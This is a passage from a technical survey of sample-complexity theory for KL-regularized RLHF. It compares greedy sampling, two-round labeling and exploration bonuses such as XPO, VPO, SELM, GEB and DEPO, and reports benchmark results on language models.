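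The gap is therefore quadratic in the reward error. Like preference labels, it ignores any constant added to all of a prompt's rewards.

In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose that $\beta = 1$ and the learner overestimates B's reward by 0.1. The gap in $J_\beta$ is then about 0.0012, while the older analysis would bound it by about 0.12. Halving the error to 0.05 reduces the gap to about a quarter of its size, 0.0003. Without the KL penalty, a learner that picks the worse of two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1 loses the full 0.1. With the penalty, the optimal policy divides its probability between the responses, and a small error in the estimates shifts that division slightly. This shift barely lowers $J_\beta$ because the slope of $J_\beta$ is zero at its maximum.

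With good coverage, the mean squared reward error after $n$ labels falls like $\log N/n$, where $N$ is the number of distinguishable reward functions in the class. The gap in $J_\beta$ then falls like $\log N/(\beta n)$, so order $\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ labels are enough to reduce it to $\varepsilon$. This is smaller than $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ only when $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ is $10{,}000 \log N$ and $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ is $1{,}000{,}000 \log N$.

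### Two rounds of labels

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved a version of the quadratic formula and a lower bound to go with it. For $\beta < 1/4$ and $\varepsilon < 1/256$, every algorithm needs at least order

$$\min\left(\frac{\log N}{\beta\varepsilon},\ \frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

comparisons on some problem to bring the gap in $J_\beta$ down to $\varepsilon$. So $1/\varepsilon$ is the best possible rate for small $\varepsilon$, and the factor $1/\beta$ is unavoidable.

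Their algorithm changes the sampling policy only once:

1. Collect $m$ labels on responses from the reference policy, fit a reward, and compute the KL-regularized optimum for it.
2. Collect $n$ labels on responses from this intermediate policy.
3. Refit the reward on all $m+n$ labels and return the KL-regularized optimum for the new estimate.

The batch sizes depend on a coverage coefficient $D^2$ that compares pairs of candidate reward functions. It is the largest squared disagreement that a pair can have on any single response, relative to the variance of the pair's disagreement over the reference policy's responses. The algorithm reaches a gap of order $\varepsilon$ in $J_\beta$ with

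$$m \approx e^{R_{\max}}\,\frac{D^2\log N}{\beta^2}, \qquad n \approx e^{R_{\max}}\,\frac{\log N}{\beta\varepsilon}.$$

The coverage coefficient $D^2$ appears only in $m$, which does not grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so coverage adds to the number of labels without multiplying the part that depends on $\varepsilon$.

The first batch only has to bring the reward error below $\beta$ on every response. The closed form divides rewards by $\beta$ before exponentiating, so errors of this size change each response's probability by a bounded factor. In the proof, the intermediate policy covers every policy that matters in the quadratic formula with a ratio of at most $e^4 \approx 55$. The second batch then gives an accurate reward estimate on the responses the final policy is likely to produce.

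If $D^2 = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and we ignore $\log N$ and the factor $e^{R_{\max}}$, the first batch has 100,000 labels. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the second batch has 10,000. If every label came from the reference policy, the same kind of argument would give a total of $D^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$, or 10 million. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the two methods need nearly the same number of labels, so using a second batch reduces the total only for errors below $\beta$.

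The on-policy bound of Kim and colleagues has the same structure. A parameter error of $\varepsilon_\theta$ causes a gap of at most $\beta\varepsilon_\theta^2$ in $J_\beta$, so with $\beta \approx 1/B$ their term $B^2/\varepsilon_\theta^2$ becomes $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$. Their policy improves over many batches, while the method of Zhao and colleagues needs only two, which would be much easier to organize for a team that has to recruit labellers for each batch.

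The drawback is that $D^2$ depends on coverage of every response. If each response has its own unrelated reward, $D^2$ is about one divided by the reference probability of the least likely response, even if no good policy would use that response. The local-coverage result avoids this requirement because it only involves policies near the reference. Its algorithm needs order $C_{\text{loc}}/(\beta\varepsilon)$ labels, up to factors in $R_{\max}$ and $N$, which improves on the $C_{\text{loc}}^2/\varepsilon^2$ that follows from the analysis of Song and colleagues. But the coverage coefficient again multiplies the rate, and Zhao and colleagues left open whether it could be made additive.

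### Where the fast rate begins

The penalty makes a difference only if it is strong enough relative to the number of labels available. Two analyses from 2026 determine how strong it must be for bandits with a finite number of responses. Both assume that the learner sees a noisy score for each response, which is simpler than seeing comparisons.

KL-UCB, an optimistic online algorithm from 2025, was the first to achieve regret logarithmic in $T$ for this problem. In each round, it raises the average score of each response $y$ by a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(y)}$, where $N(y)$ is the number of observations of $y$. It then samples from the KL-regularized optimum for these inflated scores. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, sharpened KL-UCB's regret bound for $K$ responses and proved nearly matching lower bounds.

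The logarithm comes from adding up the squared errors over repeated draws of the same response. After a response has been observed $N$ times, its squared error is about $1/N$, so successive draws contribute 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sum is about $\log T$ for each response and $K\log T/\beta$ for all of them. The high-probability bound has another factor of $\log T$.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) analyses a pessimistic algorithm for offline data that subtracts a similar term from each average score. The algorithm needs only single-policy coverage, measured by $C$, the largest probability ratio between $\pi^*_\beta$ and the reference policy. The upper bounds, for $S$ prompts with $A$ responses each, again nearly match the lower bounds.

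| Setting | Strong penalty | Weak penalty | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, total regret after $T$ rounds | $K\log^2 T/\beta$ | $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ | $\beta = \sqrt{K/T}$ |
| Offline, gap in $J_\beta$ after $n$ samples | $SAC/(\beta n)$ | $\sqrt{SAC/n}$ | $\beta = \sqrt{SAC/n}$ |

In the online setting, with ten responses and $\beta = 0.05$, the fast rate starts to help after 4,000 rounds. In the offline setting, with one prompt, ten responses, $C = 30$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it starts to help after 30,000 samples. In both settings the gap has fallen to about $\beta$ by that point, so a team that would accept a larger gap gets no benefit from the fast rate.

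Even with a weak penalty, the problem differs slightly from the ordinary bandit problem. When several responses tie for best, an unregularized learner needs to find only one of them, but the KL-regularized optimum keeps all of them in their reference proportions, however small $\beta$ is. It can therefore have good coverage even when there are many responses to tell apart. This is why the weak-penalty bound still contains the factor $A$, while the corresponding bound for plain reward does not.

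The direction of the KL divergence does not affect the exponent either. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) obtains $1/\varepsilon$ for a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, and the slower rate again applies when the penalty is weak.

### Fast rates without a bonus

Computing a bonus or a pessimistic estimate is practical for ten responses but difficult for a language model. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, showed that the fast rates require neither. Their online algorithm fits the reward to all comparisons so far and uses the KL-regularized optimum for that estimate as its next policy. Each new comparison pairs a response from this policy with one from the reference policy. "Greedy" means that the learner uses its estimate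 without adjusting it for uncertainty; the policy is still random. The regret is logarithmic in $T$, and the offline version needs order $1/\varepsilon$ labels for a gap of $\varepsilon$ in $J_\beta$.

Greedy choices fail in ordinary bandits because one unlucky result can make the learner abandon a good response for ever. The penalty rules this out. If rewards lie in $[0,1]$, every policy that could be optimal satisfies

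$$e^{-1/\beta} \le \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le e^{1/\beta}.$$

A response's probability stays within this factor of its reference probability, however badly the response does in its first comparisons. The factor is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, 55 at $\beta = 0.25$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. A strong penalty therefore makes passive exploration safe, but this protection almost disappears when the penalty is weak.

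The regret bound of Wu and colleagues also contains the eluder dimension, which measures how often new queries can surprise a learner that fits all the old ones and can be large for rich reward classes. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the regret of the same algorithm is at most of order

$$\frac{e^{2/\beta}}{\beta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}$$

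with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their argument is easiest to follow with scored responses. The quadratic formula bounds the gap in round $t$ by $1/\beta$ times the squared reward error under some policy close to the optimum. That policy's probabilities exceed those of any earlier sampling policy by at most a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$, so data from every earlier round are informative about it. Across the $t-1$ earlier rounds, the current estimate has a total squared error of only order $\log(NT/\delta)$. The error in round $t$ is then at most $e^{2/\beta}\log(NT/\delta)/(t-1)$, up to a constant, and the sum over rounds gives the other $\log T$. Nothing in the argument depends on how surprising a new query could be.

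The regret bounds for optimistic algorithms avoid the exponential factor but still depend on the eluder dimension $d_E$. They are about $\min(d_E/\beta,\sqrt{d_E T})$, up to logarithmic factors. Optimistic algorithms again have the better bound once $e^{2/\beta}\log T$ exceeds $d_E$. For $d_E = 4{,}096$ and $T = 100{,}000$, ignoring constants and factors of $\log N$, the smallest bounds are as follows:

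| Penalty | Algorithm with the smallest bound | Order of the regret |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ above 0.34 | Greedy | $e^{2/\beta}\log T/\beta$ |
| $\beta$ from 0.20 to 0.34 | Optimistic | $d_E/\beta$ |
| $\beta$ below 0.20 | Optimistic | $\sqrt{d_E T}$ |

These comparisons use upper bounds, so they do not prove that greedy sampling is worse below 0.34. Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of algorithm for 5,000 rounds on a toy problem with scored responses, three prompts, three responses and five candidate rewards. They varied $1/\beta$ from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret at small and moderate values, but optimism had lower regret when the penalty was weaker still. For a problem this small, the bounds would put the crossover near $1/\beta = 1$, at the very low end of that range. Greedy sampling therefore probably does better than its bound, but a problem with nine prompt-response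 pairs is weak evidence of where the crossover would be for a language model.

### Learning only which response is best

All these rates are for recovering the whole regularized policy, but using the reward model to select a single answer takes fewer labels. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* measures temperature-zero regret, the reward lost (ignoring the KL penalty) by returning the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. The number of offline comparisons needed to bring this regret down to $\varepsilon$ grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Online, the total regret over all rounds stays below a constant however long training continues, provided it is measured on the top-ranked response and not on the random ones sent to labellers.

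The result extends the idea behind Chen and Tan's exponential rate from linear rewards to general reward classes and to data collected by greedy sampling. It assumes that the class is compact and that, for every reward function in it and almost every prompt, the best response beats all others by at least some fixed margin. Any candidate that picks a wrong response then has an expected log loss at least $\gamma$ above that of the true reward. The learner only has to rule out candidates that are wrong by this fixed amount, and the probability of failing to do so falls exponentially with $n$. The expected error after $n$ offline comparisons is at most a constant times

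$$\exp(-cn), \qquad c = \frac{\gamma^2}{128(\log 2 + 2R)^2},$$

where $R$ limits the size of the rewards after centring them to have mean zero under the reference policy.

The $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ term describes how the number of labels grows with accuracy, but the size of that number depends heavily on $\gamma$. The proof shows by compactness that a positive $\gamma$ exists but gives no formula for it. In the earlier example, the best response had a reference probability of 0.001 and an advantage of 1. Suppose the class contains two rewards, the true one and one that gives this response a disadvantage of 1. Only about 2 pairs in 1,000 distinguish them, so $\gamma$ is about 0.0009, and under the theorem it takes roughly a billion labels to reduce the error bound by a factor of $e$. By the direct calculation for this example, about 22,000 labels were enough for a 99% chance of the right order.

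The online constant is worse because $\gamma$ is multiplied by $e^{-4R/\beta}$ to allow for the shift in sampling. At $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, this shrinks $c$ by a factor of about 9 million. The bound on total regret is roughly proportional to $1/c$, so it can be larger than the regret any training run would accumulate.

The margin condition is also hard to satisfy. Language models can word the same good answer in many ways, and labellers would be nearly indifferent between some of them. Even the paper's simulation, with six responses and 20,000 prompts, rejected 46 random candidates for the true reward before finding one with a gap of at least 0.2 on every prompt. The class of rewards fitted to the data still violated the condition because it included a reward that scores all responses equally. On the accepted problem, the cumulative error nevertheless levelled off after roughly 100 rounds.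 In the offline setting, exponential decay fitted the errors better than $1/n$ decay, with an $R^2$ of 0.88 against 0.66 on a log scale.

### What remains for plain reward

The main objection to the $1/\varepsilon$ rates is that the KL penalty makes the problem easier partly by making the target a policy with lower expected reward. In the three-response example, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ has an expected reward of only 0.70 out of a possible 2.

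One can try to recover plain reward by making $\beta$ small. Let $y^*$ be the best response to a prompt. A policy that always gives $y^*$ pays a penalty of $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*))$, so the regularized optimum is worth at least $r^*(y^*)$ minus that amount. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in $J_\beta$ therefore loses at most

$$\varepsilon + \beta\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*)}$$

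in plain reward. To keep the second term below $\varepsilon$, $\beta$ has to shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The rate $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ then becomes $\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*))/\varepsilon^2$, and the fast rate is gone. In the two-stage algorithm, the term $D^2/\beta^2$ grows like $D^2/\varepsilon^2$ as well, so coverage multiplies the rate after all.

The consequences are much worse for greedy sampling. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*) = 0.001$ and a total loss of 0.1 divided equally between the two terms, $\beta$ is about 0.007, and $e^{2/\beta}$ has around 120 digits. Optimistic bounds degrade only to $\sqrt{d_E T}$, which corresponds to order $d_E/\varepsilon^2$ labels. Ji and colleagues also warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularized regret may not have optimal regret in plain reward. Without a margin between the best response and the rest, the worst-case rate for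 plain reward remains $1/\varepsilon^2$, whether or not training includes a penalty.

How much this matters depends on why the penalty is there. If varied responses are a goal in themselves, $J_\beta$ at a fixed $\beta$ is a sensible measure of success and the fast rates apply to it. If the penalty only guards against errors in the reward estimate, a team with more labels should use a smaller $\beta$, so rates at a fixed $\beta$ no longer describe its goal. The guarantee for greedy sampling is weakest when $\beta$ is small. The exponential factor in that guarantee is not just the result of a loose proof, since Xie and colleagues show that online DPO without an exploration bonus can need a number of labels exponential in $1/\beta$.

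## Exploration bonuses in online preference optimization

When $\beta$ is small, online DPO can run for a very long time without trying the best response. Xie and colleagues prove this for a single prompt with two responses. For every sufficiently small $\beta$, there is a reference policy for which online DPO, with constant probability, keeps a gap of at least 1/8 in $J_\beta$ for its first $\frac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. At $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds with one label each. Iterative DPO and offline DPO fail in the same way.

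An example shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose the better of two responses has a reward advantage of 1 and probability $p = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$ under the reference policy, which is about 4 in a million at $\beta = 0.01$. In $1/(2p)$ rounds the reference policy produces $1/p$ responses, and there is a 37% chance that none of them is the better one. Every comparison is then between two copies of the worse response. The DPO loss on such a pair is $\log 2$ for every policy, so minimizing it does not move the policy away from the reference. Yet a policy that always gave the better response would gain almost 1 in reward and incur a KL penalty of only $\beta\log(1/p) = 1/8$. When the penalty is weak, exponentially rare responses are worth learning, but passive exploration can find them only by sampling them from the reference policy.

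The bound falls quickly as $\beta$ rises, to about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and 6 at $\beta = 0.05$, so it is a serious obstacle only when the penalty is very weak.

### Optimism when labels show only differences

An optimistic learner can fit the reward with a bonus for reward functions under which a high value is achievable. Let $\ell(r)$ be the negative log likelihood of the labels and $J^*(r)$ the highest KL-regularized value that any policy could achieve if $r$ were the true reward. The learner minimizes $\ell(r) - \alpha J^*(r)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus, and then uses the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward. In the example, no label contradicts a high reward for the unseen response. If rewards lie in $[0,1]$, the optimistic estimate of its reward is 1, and the factor $e^{1/\beta} = e^{100}$ outweighs its tiny reference probability. The next policy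 gives this response almost every time, and a few labels are enough to confirm or correct the estimate.

But adding a constant to all rewards raises $J^*(r)$ without changing the likelihood or the policy, so the learner could increase its bonus for ever and explore nothing. The bonus needs an anchor, and the closed form of the optimal policy provides one. For every response, $r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\log Z(x)$, and $J^*(r)$ is the average of $\beta\log Z(x)$ over prompts. Averaging the left side over responses from any distribution $\nu$ therefore gives

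$$J^*(r) = \mathbb{E}_\nu[r] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\nu\left[\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right].$$

If we require the average reward under $\nu$ to be zero, raising $J^*(r)$ is the same as lowering the average log probability of $\nu$'s responses. Optimism then adds one term to the DPO loss.

With $\nu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the anchored value is the gain over the reference policy. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, this gain is 0.14 at $\beta = 1$, so the average log ratio over reference responses is −0.14. Raising the estimated reward of C from 2 to 4 lowers the average log ratio to −0.36. The labels only weakly constrain this estimate, because 98% of the reference policy's pairs do not contain C.

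### How XPO works

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, does the following in round $t$:

1. Draw a prompt $x_t$, a response $y_t$ from the current policy and a response $\tilde y_t$ from the reference policy.
2. Obtain the label and add the comparison to the dataset.
3. Choose the next policy by minimizing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\sum_{i\le t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$ over the policy class.

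Only the last term and the source of the second response differ from online DPO. The last term uses reference responses already in the dataset, so it requires no extra sampling.

The DPO loss fits the policy's implicit reward to the labels, while the added term lowers the implicit reward of ordinary responses. Since probabilities sum to one, the probability taken from those responses must go to others, which can include rare ones as long as this doesn't conflict with the labels. If labels then show that a rare response is bad, keeping its probability high increases the DPO loss by more than the bonus offsets.

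The guarantee depends on coverability, which replaces the reference policy in the coverage coefficient with the best possible data distribution $\mu$:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\,\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\max_{x,y}\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

In the two-response example, a uniform $\mu$ gives a coefficient of at most 2, while the reference policy's coverage coefficient is about 270,000. For a single prompt, $C_{\text{cov}}$ equals $\sum_y \max_\pi \pi(y)$, which is roughly the number of responses that some policy in the class strongly favours. This number can be very large for language models. If the class contains a separate policy for each of a million paraphrases, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at least a million, even if all the paraphrases are equally good. Xie and colleagues also prove a more general theorem whose coefficient accounts for the structure of the rewards and stays polynomial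 in the dimension for linear problems.

The theorem assumes that the policy class contains $\pi^*_\beta$ and that no implicit reward in it exceeds $V_{\max}$ in size. For a suitable $\alpha$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \lesssim (V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

On the order of $C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ labels are therefore enough for a gap of $\varepsilon$ in $J_\beta$, up to logarithms and factors in $V_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. The bound does not grow exponentially with $1/\beta$, so $\beta$ can shrink as labels accumulate, which also gives a guarantee for the unregularized reward.

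The bound is still large. With $R_{\max} = V_{\max} = 1$ and $C_{\text{cov}} = 2$, a gap of 1/8 requires about 28,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a class of 1,000 policies and $\delta = 0.1$, the logarithmic factors multiply this by roughly 10,000. With these values, the theorem guarantees that XPO needs fewer labels than online DPO only when $\beta$ is below about 0.006, though the advantage grows very fast as $\beta$ decreases further.

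### Why the reference response helps the proof

The proof starts from an exact formula for the gap of any policy $\pi$:

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi - \log\pi^*_\beta\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e_\pi(y,y')\big],$$

where $e_\pi(y,y')$ is the amount by which the policy's implicit reward overstates the true reward difference between $y$ and $y'$. The bonus acts on the first expectation. The second is an average error over pairs with one response from the policy and one from the reference, and XPO labels pairs of exactly this kind.

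Labels from earlier rounds limit the squared error on pairs from earlier policies. The new policy may favour responses that those policies rarely produced, so the error on its pairs could be much larger. This cannot happen often, because once a policy has given a response substantial probability, later estimates are fitted to labels on it and the response is no longer new. The error added by moving from old policies to new ones, summed over all rounds, therefore depends on $C_{\text{cov}}$ instead of on the reference policy's coverage.

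It remains to show that minimizing the combined objective controls both parts. The optimal policy $\pi^*_\beta$ has no error in its implicit reward, so the policy that minimizes the objective must do at least as well on it as $\pi^*_\beta$, apart from sampling noise. A larger $\alpha$ makes the policy more optimistic but makes it fit the labels less closely, and choosing $\alpha$ to best balance these effects gives the rate $1/\sqrt T$.

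### VPO, SELM and GSHF

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi et al., 2024) derives its bonus directly from $J^*(r)$. Its algorithm, VPO, requires rewards to average zero under a user-chosen calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ and adds a term that lowers the log probability of that policy's responses. For offline data, VPO reverses the sign of this term to make the learner pessimistic.

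VPO draws both responses from the current policy. For linear rewards with features of length at most 1 and weights of length at most $B$, its regret is of order $e^{2B+B/\beta}\sqrt{K d T}$, up to logarithms, where $K$ is the largest ratio of $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The $\sqrt{T}$ rate is standard, but the exponential factor is about 160,000 at $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so the theorem does not show that VPO avoids the failure of online DPO.

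This factor probably comes from the sampler. The analysis requires accurate rewards on $\pi_{\text{cal}}$'s responses, and the current policy may produce one of them up to $Ke^{2B/\beta}$ times less often than $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ does. The square root of that ratio is the factor $e^{B/\beta}\sqrt K$ in the bound. XPO has no such factor because it always labels a response from the reference policy.

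In *Self-Exploring Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) anchor the reward to the reference policy, as XPO does. Their bonus uses the new policy's reward minus the reference policy's, and substituting the closed form again leaves the average log probability of reference responses. The algorithm they ran on language models, SELM, departs from this derivation. It splits an existing preference dataset into three parts, and for each part the current model generates one new response per prompt. A ranking model ranks it with the two responses in the dataset, and training uses the best and the worst. The updated model then becomes the reference for the next part.

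Their theorem covers a version closer to XPO and follows the proof of Xie and colleagues. For log-linear policies it gives a bound of order $d\,e^{2R_{\max}}\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ labels, but it assumes that the log ratio of every policy to the reference is at most $R_{\max}$, whereas XPO's theorem limits only $\beta$ times the log ratio. Finding the rare response in the two-response example would require an $R_{\max}$ of about $1/(8\beta)$. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ would then grow like $e^{1/(4\beta)}$, so the guarantee as stated can still be exponential in $1/\beta$.

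Gibbs sampling from human feedback (GSHF), proposed by Xiong and colleagues, explores without changing the loss. It uses a second policy chosen to maximize uncertainty about the difference in reward between it and the main policy. Each batch therefore covers a direction of feature space that earlier batches covered poorly, and for linear rewards the number of batches is of order $d$, up to logarithmic factors. Xie and colleagues classify this work as passive exploration, although choosing a policy for its uncertainty is deliberate exploration. The scheme is difficult to use in practice because maximizing an uncertainty measure over all policies is hard for a language model.

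| Algorithm | How it explores | Second response in the theory | Class of rewards or policies | Can the guarantee be exponential in $1/\beta$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Lowers the log probability of reference responses | Reference policy | General, with bounded implicit rewards | No |
| VPO | Lowers the log probability of calibration responses | Current policy | Linear rewards | Yes |
| SELM | Same term as XPO | Similar to XPO | General, with bounded log ratios | Yes, through the bound on log ratios |
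| GSHF | Chooses a second policy for its uncertainty | Second policy | Linear rewards | No |

### When a bonus changes nothing

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind these bonuses is flawed. They consider a learner that adds $\alpha\max_\pi J_\beta$, computed under the estimated reward, to its reward-fitting objective and then optimizes the policy with the usual KL penalty. They state in a lemma that this learner reaches the same set of policies as one without the bonus.

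The lemma follows from the formula for $J^*(r)$. Any reward is the implicit reward of its optimal policy plus a shift $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. The likelihood depends only on the implicit reward, and $J^*(r)$ is the average of $c(x)$. So the bonus favours rewards with a large shift, but the shift doesn't affect the policy. Li and colleagues set the shift to zero in their proof, which removes the bonus.

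This objection is valid for a bonus without an anchor, but Mei and colleagues had already identified the shift as a problem and introduced calibration to address it. Setting the average reward under $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ to zero makes the shift depend on the policy, so the bonus no longer cancels. Li and colleagues attribute the unanchored formula to VPO and SELM in their main text, but acknowledge in an appendix that both methods modify it and that the resulting losses can work. The lemma does not affect XPO's theorem either, because the theorem's proof uses the log probabilities of reference responses directly and contains no unanchored maximum.

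Two of their other criticisms are harder to dismiss. First, VPO's implementation uses rejected responses in place of samples from the calibration policy, and nothing ensures that the rewards of those responses average zero. Second, when the penalty is forward KL or the Hellinger distance, the unanchored bonus does not cancel. It is largest when the policy equals the reference policy, so it discourages the learner from moving away from the reference.

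The proposed repair, the general exploratory bonus (GEB), starts from the condition that a bonus should push up a response's probability more strongly when the reference policy produces that response less often. Under the usual KL penalty, GEB is the average over reference responses of a decreasing function of $\pi(y\mid x)$. The paper tests three choices of this function: $-\pi$, $1/\pi$ and $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$. Choosing $-\log\pi$ gives the bonus in XPO and SELM, which therefore also satisfies the condition.

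The condition is much weaker than a regret bound because it concerns only the direction of a gradient and does not bound the number of labels needed. In practice, Li and colleagues compute the bonus only on rejected responses, to avoid lowering the probability of preferred ones, whereas the theory averages over reference responses.

### A bonus computed from past comparisons

All the bonuses added to the DPO loss so far use rarity under a fixed policy as a stand-in for uncertainty. A response that the reference policy rarely produces gets the same bonus no matter how often it has been labeled. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEPO, a method that instead computes uncertainty from the comparisons already collected.

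DEPO represents a response by the average of a frozen language model's last hidden layer over the response's tokens, projected at random to 512 dimensions. Let $\psi$ be the feature difference between two responses, and let $V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s\le t}\psi_s\psi_s^\top$ collect the differences from past comparisons. The uncertainty of a pair is

$$b_t = c_t\sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1}\psi}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, if the same unit vector has occurred in 99 comparisons, the uncertainty in that direction is a tenth of its original value, but those comparisons do not reduce the uncertainty in perpendicular directions. In its theoretical form, DEPO adds the bonus $b_t$ to the implicit reward difference before computing the probability that the new policy's response wins, which gives an optimistic estimate of that probability.

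Computing this bonus exactly requires new samples at every update, so the implementation reuses stored pairs. For a stored pair, $b_t$ is fixed, so it can affect training only by changing the slope of the logistic function. When training starts from the reference policy, all implicit rewards are zero, and a larger $b_t$ makes the slope smaller. At least at first, the bonus therefore has the weakest effect on the most uncertain pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the method's purpose.

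The theorem for DEPO bounds preference regret, the total shortfall in the probability that its response beats the one it is compared with, so its rate is not comparable with the gap in $J_\beta$. In the worst case, the exploration term in the bound is of order $d\sqrt T$. Zhang, Tang and colleagues present a second bound as an improvement on easier problems, but it can improve on the first only in constants and logarithms. It assumes that every direction of feature space has variance at least $\gamma$ in each round, and its exploration term is $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ plus a term that grows at most logarithmically with $T$. Because the feature differences have length at most 1, $\gamma$ cannot exceed $1/d$, so the second bound is also at least $d\sqrt T$.

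### Results on language models

The table compares the bonuses with iterative DPO after three rounds of training. The first two rows come from the SELM experiments, the next two from experiments by Li and colleagues, and the last two from the DEPO experiments. AlpacaEval scores are win rates in percent, and in-domain scores are win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts. GEB scores are ranges over its three versions.

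| Model and test | DPO | SELM | XPO | VPO | GEB | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 22.2 | 24.3 | | | | |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 33.2 | 34.7 | | | | |
| Mistral Instruct, in-domain | 78.4 | 77.6 | 79.7 | 78.6 | 79.7–81.0 | |
| Llama 3 8B SFT, in-domain | 73.1 | 74.2 | 72.4 | 71.6 | 74.3–75.0 | |
| Llama 3 8B SFT, in-domain | 72.5 | | 72.9 | | | 74.1 |
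| Llama 3 8B SFT, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 36.1 | | 38.2 | | | 41.6 |

Reward or ranking models produced all the labels. SELM's training set has about 61,000 prompts, so responses to roughly 20,000 prompts were ranked in each of its three rounds. Within each set of experiments, the methods used the same prompts and number of rounds.

Most of the differences are small, and the older bonuses do not beat DPO reliably. XPO beats DPO in three of four comparisons and trails in the fourth. SELM's lead over DPO on Llama 3 shrinks to 0.8 points if we compare it with DPO's best round, the second, instead of its last. Every version of GEB beats DPO on the in-domain tests, but on AlpacaEval one version scored 24.9% and another 28.3%, compared with 25.7% for DPO. DEPO's lead on AlpacaEval is the largest in the table and well outside the reported variation of about 0.6 points. Part of that lead may have little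 to do with measuring uncertainty, since POPO, an earlier method with a related bonus but no uncertainty term, reached 40.1%.

These comparisons measure final quality for a fixed number of labels, but the DEPO experiments also allow a rough estimate of the labels saved. On the in-domain test, DPO reached 72.5% after three rounds. After two rounds, with two thirds of the labels, XPO was at 67.3%, POPO at 68.2% and DEPO at 68.9%. None of them matched DPO's final score, so they saved less than a third of the labels.

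The theory predicts a large benefit only when the starting model rarely produces good responses, which is unlikely for ordinary chat prompts. Li and colleagues tested the harder case in one experiment. They took about 17,000 mathematics problems, removed the roughly 5,000 that Qwen2.5 7B could solve within two attempts, and trained on the rest, using an automatic checker to judge the answers. With DPO, the model solved an average of 56.9% of test problems within 16 attempts across three benchmarks, compared with 61.9% to 62.8% for the three versions of GEB. This is the best evidence so far that a bonus helps when good responses are rare, though the experiment did not include XPO, SELM or VPO.

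DEPO's gains were less even on programming problems. On LiveCodeBench, with test results as labels, it solved 18.8% of medium problems, compared with 14.5% for DPO. The gain was smaller on hard problems, where DEPO solved 9.7% and DPO solved 8.7%.

Other tests give little information about rare responses. Mei and colleagues ran VPO on simulated problems with 10 and 50 responses. The bonus slightly increased regret in the first 100 rounds and reduced it in the long run, but they used $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, where the penalty already keeps every response reasonably likely. Li and colleagues found that GEB produced more responses that were unlikely under the reference policy, but the text was hardly more varied. The share of two-word sequences that were distinct was 27.0% for DPO and 26.9% to 27.4% for GEB.

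### Should both responses come from the current policy?

Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can make exploration fail at small $\beta$, even if the reference policy has good coverage. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' theorem that on-policy DPO converges quickly with pairs drawn this way.

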